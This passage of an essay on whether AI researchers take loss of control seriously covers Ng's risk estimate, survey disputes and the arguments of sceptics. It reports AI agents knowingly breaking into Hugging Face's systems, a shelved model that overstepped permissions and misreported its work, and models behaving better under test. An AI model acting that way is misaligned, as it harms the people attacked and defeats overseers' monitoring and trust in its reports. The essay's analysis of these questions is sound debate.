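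None of this proves that people will lose control. A machine can prove theorems without threatening anyone, and Ng can drop his timescale and still see no realistic path to catastrophe, which is roughly what he has done.

### Ng's later position

In 2023, the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Extinction Risk* called for making the reduction of extinction risk from AI a global priority. Ng said he respected many of the signatories, asked for "a real conversation" about the subject, and invited suggestions of thoughtful people to talk to. That December, in *Written Statement of Andrew Ng Before the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum*, he said he had spoken with many of the leading people worried about this risk and still "just [didn't] get it".

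Ng also estimated the risk by multiplying three probabilities. He put the chance that a top AI system adopts a goal that involves wiping out humanity at less than 1 in 1,000, the chance that other leading systems fail to raise the alarm or stop it at less than 1 in 100, and the chance that it then gets the means to do it at less than 1 in 100. The product is 1 in 10 million over a century. He presented this as an illustration of the method and said some of his assumptions were debatable.

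The method is useful because it shows where people disagree. If the first figure is 1 in 10 and the second is 1 in 2, the answer becomes 1 in 2,000, with no change to the third. The Hugging Face incident bears on the first two figures. Ng had argued that advanced systems already know people want them to obey the law. But the agents knew the break-in was wrong and did it anyway, as his own newsletter, The Batch, acknowledges. Hundreds of them joined in, which is not what he expected other AI systems to do, although they all ran at one company and a rival's models might have behaved differently. OpenAI said that monitors reading the agents' reasoning would have flagged the attack more than a day in advance if it had been using them on those tests. The incident has little bearing on the third figure, because killing every human is much harder than breaking into a company's computers. But people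 could lose control of their future without anyone being killed.

The statement to the Senate also included a request for more money for government agencies to study AI catastrophes and estimate how likely they are. This seems inconsistent with the Mars remark, because if it is worth paying people to study how a disaster could happen, there is something productive to do about it now.

Ng still thinks general AI is a long way off. In February 2026 he said AGI was decades away, according to PYMNTS's *AI Pioneer Andrew Ng Expects Decades-Long Wait For AGI*. That is much sooner than the "hundreds" or "thousands" of years he mentioned in 2015, though he was then talking about AI turning evil, which he might expect to come later or never. In *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence* (2026), he proposed a test in which a judge gives a machine several days of work at a computer, such as training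 for a job in a call centre and then taking the calls. The judge does not reveal the task in advance, and the machine passes if it does as well as a skilled person.

He has become, if anything, more dismissive of the risk of extinction. *Where AI pioneers Hinton, Li and Ng converge and diverge* (Buntz, 2026) reports that at a conference in August he accused leading AI companies of spreading fear to get laws against open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. In September he told Bloomberg TV that warnings of extinction were "much more science fiction than science". Some companies may well have such motives, but their warnings could still be true. Long before any of these companies existed, Russell was asking what would happen if AI succeeded.

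The two men disagree less about current systems than this suggests. The Batch recommends that developers train agents to stop when they cannot finish a task within the rules, and catch the ones that don't stop. It treats this as ordinary software engineering that doesn't require a pause in AI development. Russell would want developers to prove that these safeguards work before they release the model.

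## Do AI researchers take loss of control seriously?

Ng has spent his career in AI, so ignorance of the field can't explain his scepticism. Harris complained to Russell that computer scientists often attributed other people's worries about AI to such ignorance, and dismissed their arguments because they came from outsiders. Two of the most famous people warning about AI in 2016, the physicist Stephen Hawking and the entrepreneur Elon Musk, were not AI researchers. Russell recalls in his 2019 article that Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI, accused both of Luddism.

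Russell replied to Harris that founders of the field, including Turing and Wiener, had voiced these worries first. In the 2019 article he adds I. J. Good, who worked with Turing during the war, and Marvin Minsky, who helped establish AI as a discipline. These examples show that well-informed people have worried too, but they don't show that the founders were right, and neither Turing nor Wiener ever saw a system like today's.

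In *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021), the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy doubts that AI researchers are the right experts to ask about AI's dangers, just as an expert on cement does not necessarily know where to put a building's emergency exits. He adds that people whose income depends on AI have a reason not to find it dangerous. The point about expertise is fair, but it applies equally to AI researchers who are worried. Yampolskiy is also impatient with "professional atheists" who give opinions on AI safety, a group that would probably include Harris.

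### Black boxes

Russell told Harris that colleagues often reassured him that AI systems will do what people want because people design them. He said this argument fails for black boxes, which are systems whose inner workings not even their makers understand.

Engineers choose a neural network's overall structure and write the program that trains it. The network starts with random numbers inside it, and the training program repeatedly makes small adjustments to them to bring the network's output closer to what the engineers asked for. Nobody chooses the final numbers or knows what most of them do. In a debate with Steven Pinker, published by the Future of Life Institute as *Steven Pinker and Stuart Russell on the Foundations* (2020), Russell described a network with a thousand layers of 20,000 units each. He said most people would not have expected anyone to be able to train such a network,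 so the method's success surprised even researchers in the field.

People rely on things they don't understand. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before anyone worked out how it relieves pain, because experience had shown what it did. Developers can likewise test an AI system without understanding how it works. But unlike a drug, a capable AI system might recognise a test and behave better during it. By 2026, interpretability researchers, who study the insides of trained networks, could identify many of the concepts a model uses and sometimes trace how it reaches an answer, but they could not reliably determine its aims.

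### The dispute of autumn 2016

Two months before the episode, Etzioni published an article in *MIT Technology Review* arguing that experts did not see superintelligent AI as a threat to humanity. His evidence was a one-question survey. In March 2016, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) sent it on his behalf to 193 of its fellows, who are researchers with a long record of important work. The survey gave Bostrom's definition of superintelligence and asked, "When do you think we will achieve Superintelligence?"

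AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* reports that 80 fellows replied, a response rate of 41%. None expected superintelligence within 10 years, 7.5% chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5% chose more than 25 years, and 25% chose never. Etzioni called 25 years "beyond the foreseeable horizon" and concluded that the experts were not worried.

Russell was one of the 67.5%. On 2 November, three weeks before Harris released the episode, he and Allan Dafoe, then a political scientist at Yale, replied in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. They objected that Etzioni had not asked anybody about a threat to humanity. Bostrom had asked about this in the survey Etzioni was trying to refute.

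Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, describe that earlier survey. In 2012 and 2013 they wrote to 549 people in four groups and got 170 replies, or 31%. Two groups had attended conferences that one or both of them had organised, and a third belonged to the Greek AI association. The fourth consisted of the 100 most-cited living authors in AI, of whom 29 replied. The survey asked respondents to assume that machines could do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. They then had to divide 100% among five possible long-run effects on humanity. These are the averages:

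| Effect on humanity | Most-cited authors | All respondents |
|---|---|---|
| Extremely good | 20% | 24% |
| On balance good | 40% | 28% |
| More or less neutral | 19% | 17% |
| On balance bad | 13% | 13% |
| Extremely bad (existential catastrophe) | 8% | 18% |

Dafoe and Russell reported that more than half of the most-cited authors gave the two bad outcomes a combined chance of at least 15%. Müller and Bostrom published only averages in their paper but put the individual answers online, so this figure presumably comes from those answers. It is consistent with the table, where the most-cited authors' average for the two outcomes combined is 21%.

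However, more than half of 29 people could be as few as 15, and "on balance bad" could mean mass unemployment or a surveillance state, with people still in charge of the machines. The most-cited authors gave catastrophe only an 8% chance. Respondents also knew who was asking, and the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who had spoken at one of the conferences, refused to answer "such a biased questionnaire". When Müller and Bostrom pressed some non-respondents, two more of the most-cited authors answered. Both expected capable machines earlier than their group's average, so their answers don't support the suspicion that sceptics about the timing had chosen not to reply, but two people are far too few to rule it out.

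Dafoe and Russell's main point does not depend on the quality of Bostrom's survey. The chance of a catastrophe from superintelligence is the chance that someone builds it, multiplied by the chance that it then goes badly. Etzioni asked only about the first. Two fellows who both expected superintelligence in 2060 would give him the same answer, even if one thought it would almost certainly be harmless and the other thought it would probably end in disaster. Only the 25% who answered "never" had given a reason not to fear superintelligence, and even they might have feared less capable AI. A distant date leaves more time to prepare, which makes the problem less urgent, but someone who expects a distant date can still think the danger is real.

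The two surveys did not disagree much about dates. The most-cited authors in Müller and Bostrom's survey gave a median date of 2050 for a 50% chance of machines that could do most human jobs, which is less demanding than superintelligence. Anyone who accepted that date would naturally have answered "more than 25 years" in Etzioni's survey.

Dafoe and Russell also responded to Etzioni's complaint that gloomy predictions ignore the benefits of AI, such as fewer medical errors. They compared it to telling nuclear engineers who study meltdowns that they are forgetting about cheap electricity. They recalled that in September 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting energy from atoms as "moonshine", less than a day before Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. The story is a good warning against confident predictions that something will never happen, but it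 is a selected example, and plenty of predicted technologies have not arrived.

Etzioni's published response was short and friendly. He apologised for having quoted an anonymous AAAI fellow who likened Bostrom to Donald Trump. He welcomed what he saw as agreement that scientists should judge claims about AI risk by data and that the media had misrepresented Bostrom's work. He wrote that the two sides still differed on many details, but "time will tell". He did not explain how people's answers about dates could show what they thought about danger.

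### What researchers have said since

AI researchers had disagreed for decades about whether to take loss of control seriously. Müller and Bostrom mention a poll of 67 British and American computer scientists from about 1972. Of those who answered a question about the risk of machines eventually taking over human affairs, about half called it negligible and most of the others called it substantial. Yampolskiy quotes a 2009 AAAI panel that was sceptical about "large-scale loss of control of intelligent systems".

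The research group AI Impacts later put the question to far more people. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) reports surveys of 738 people in 2022 and, in October 2023, of 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues. One version of the question in the 2023 survey asked for the probability that AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The 1,321 people who answered it gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). Depending on the wording, 38% to 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction.

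Grace and colleagues found that 68% of respondents thought good outcomes from very capable AI were more likely than bad ones. But nearly half of this group put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 5% or more.

About 15% of those invited took part, and critics said that worried people were more likely to do so. The lead author, Katja Grace, replies that the invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress". She also notes in *FAQ* that the median was still 5% among respondents who had thought little or not at all about the social effects of machines smarter than people. This is good evidence that committed worriers did not produce the result, but it makes the number less impressive, since people who have barely considered a question can't know much about the answer. Dietterich made a similar criticism in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, saying he doubted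 that most respondents were doing a careful risk analysis.

The survey's results support him, because forecasts changed greatly with the wording. Researchers gave an even chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047. Those asked about every occupation instead put the even chance at 2116, although the two events are nearly the same. The 5% is best read as a sign that a typical AI researcher does not rule out catastrophe. Grace similarly defends the survey as evidence against the common claim that nobody who works in AI is worried.

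The extinction statement of May 2023 made that claim hard to repeat. It placed the risk of extinction from AI "alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". Russell signed it, and so did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The one-sentence statement gave no probability and proposed no policy, so people could sign it and go on building more capable systems. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) acknowledges that experts still do not agree on how likely loss of control is.

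The newest large survey, *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026), seems at first to point the other way. It analysed answers from 4,260 researchers. Only 3% named existential risk when asked what one thing worried them most about AI. Malicious use came first with 11%, followed by misuse, misinformation and jobs. The survey also found that 87% thought AI's benefits at least matched its risks.

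A question about someone's greatest worry cannot measure how seriously they take the others. A researcher who puts the chance of extinction at 5% could reasonably name misinformation, because it is already happening. The 3% also depends on how the team sorted the answers. Karanam's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* lists "alignment and control" (4.0%) and "disempowerment" (1.0%) separately from existential risk (3.4% before rounding). Together, the three categories account for at most 8.4%, because one answer could fall into several categories. That is still a minority, but it would put loss of control close to misinformation.

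O'Donovan and colleagues invited 99,516 people to take their survey. They report a response rate of 7.6%, which counts everyone who started it, but they analysed answers from about 4% of those invited. They collected the answers in the summer of 2024, so the survey cannot show what researchers thought after the Hugging Face incident two years later.

### The case against worrying

O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that researchers mostly see AI as "normal technology", a phrase they take from the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI to electricity, which took decades to change how factories worked. They argue that an intelligent system has power only if people give it some, and that organisations are slow to trust new tools with anything important. In their view, a machine that took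 instructions too literally, as in the Midas story, would fail at ordinary errands long before anyone put it in charge of medical research. They also argue that giving a system the right goals is only one way to keep it safe, since its users can also limit what it has access to, monitor it and keep other systems ready to stop it.

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is a serious challenge to Russell because it questions whether anyone would put a machine in charge of the world. But it depends on people using the controls, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face did so during tests that OpenAI's monitors did not cover. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly call that an ordinary failure with an ordinary remedy. Their argument is weaker if competition pushes companies to give agents wide access before the agents have proved trustworthy, or if a system behaves well for years because it benefits from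 being trusted.

Yann LeCun, who long led AI research at Facebook, thinks people who fear loss of control confuse intelligence with the drives evolution gave animals. In a passage Russell quotes, LeCun says AIs will have no self-preservation instincts or jealousy "unless we build these emotions into them". Russell replies with the coffee argument, in which the machine protects itself without any such emotion. LeCun's comparison with jet engines is a better argument. Engineers made the engines extremely reliable through decades of testing and refinement, without first solving "jet safety" in theory, and he expects designers to build limits into AI systems in the same gradual way. That works if early failures are small enough to learn from. Wiener's condition also applies, since engineers can improve a design only while they can still take it out of service.

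Pinker agrees with part of Russell's argument. In the 2020 debate he said that being intelligent does not give a system any particular goals, which is close to the orthogonality thesis. He finds this reassuring because it means that intelligence does not bring a wish to dominate. Russell thinks a system could still seek power and survival, because they are useful for almost any goal. Pinker added that reasoning can lead to a kind of morality once someone's interests depend on how others treat them, since they cannot then insist that only their own interests count. But a superintelligence might not depend on how people treated it, so this argument is least reassuring about the most powerful systems.

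Russell also responds to Pinker's other argument, which appeals to safety culture. He says the flaw to look for in AI is the standard model itself, his name for machines that pursue a fixed objective. He also warns that people can lose the benefits of a technology if they neglect its safety. From 1991 to 2010, the world added new nuclear capacity at about a tenth of the rate in the years just before Chernobyl.

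### What the laboratories say and do

By 2026, some of the most alarming statements came from inside AI companies. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that Jacob Coxon, a researcher leaving Anthropic in September, accused the leading laboratories of "gambling with our lives". Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, backed him, put the chance of human extinction within a decade at over 10%, and said the company still had no plan for keeping superintelligence under human control. The same week, Paul Christiano, who had just joined OpenAI's board, wrote that without better alignment he expected people to "permanently lose control" of a superintelligence.

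Axios notes that prominent figures in AI had been saying things similar to Hubinger's post for years. Some readers took the post for marketing because Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public, but it would have been an odd way to attract investors. A better reason for caution is that a company gives up little by saying such things if it carries on as before.

OpenAI did make sacrifices. It paused a large training run and, according to its *path to astra*, restarted it on 28 August after introducing new safety and security requirements. In September it said it did not believe the industry had solved its problems well enough to keep "scaling at maximum speed for much longer" (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI reveals more instances of concerning AI model behaviors during testing*). On 28 September it confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October.

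*OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) explains why OpenAI dropped the release. The model was better than its predecessors at finishing difficult tasks without help. But it was less honest with users than its immediate predecessor about what it had and hadn't done, and more likely to continue without asking permission and to use outside tools when this might be unsafe. Zeff calls the decision a rare case of a major developer dropping a release over safety.

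Pinker could reasonably count this as safety culture at work. But a model that misreports its own work is also a poor product, so the decision doesn't show what OpenAI would do with a model that was dangerous and very profitable. The tests could catch only the deception that the model failed to hide. OpenAI had also still built the model it shelved, and Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, seems to recognise this. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports her saying that development had to be safe inside the company as well as after release. OpenAI meanwhile turned to making its future models safer, and it expected them to be even more capable.

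In November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that laboratories agree to limit how capable their models become. Agreement matters because a company that stopped alone would risk losing customers to those that continued. But a company can propose limits or issue warnings without yet having to give up much.

### Believing it without feeling it

In his TED talk, Harris said that people, himself included, seemed unable to feel an appropriate emotion about the danger. He thought most of his audience would find destruction by AI rather fun to think about, unlike a global famine. He borrowed an example from Russell, in which an alien civilisation sends a message that it will arrive on Earth in 50 years. People would presumably feel more urgency about that than they do about AI, even if they thought the two equally likely.

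In his conversation with Russell, Harris returned to the point that someone can follow the argument, find no mistake in it, and still not be frightened. Harris thinks this is a failure of imagination, but it could also be a sensible reluctance to trust a long chain of plausible steps, any of which might be wrong. The surveys can't distinguish between these explanations. A researcher who estimates a 5% chance of extinction and goes back to work may not have taken in what that means, or may never have quite believed it.
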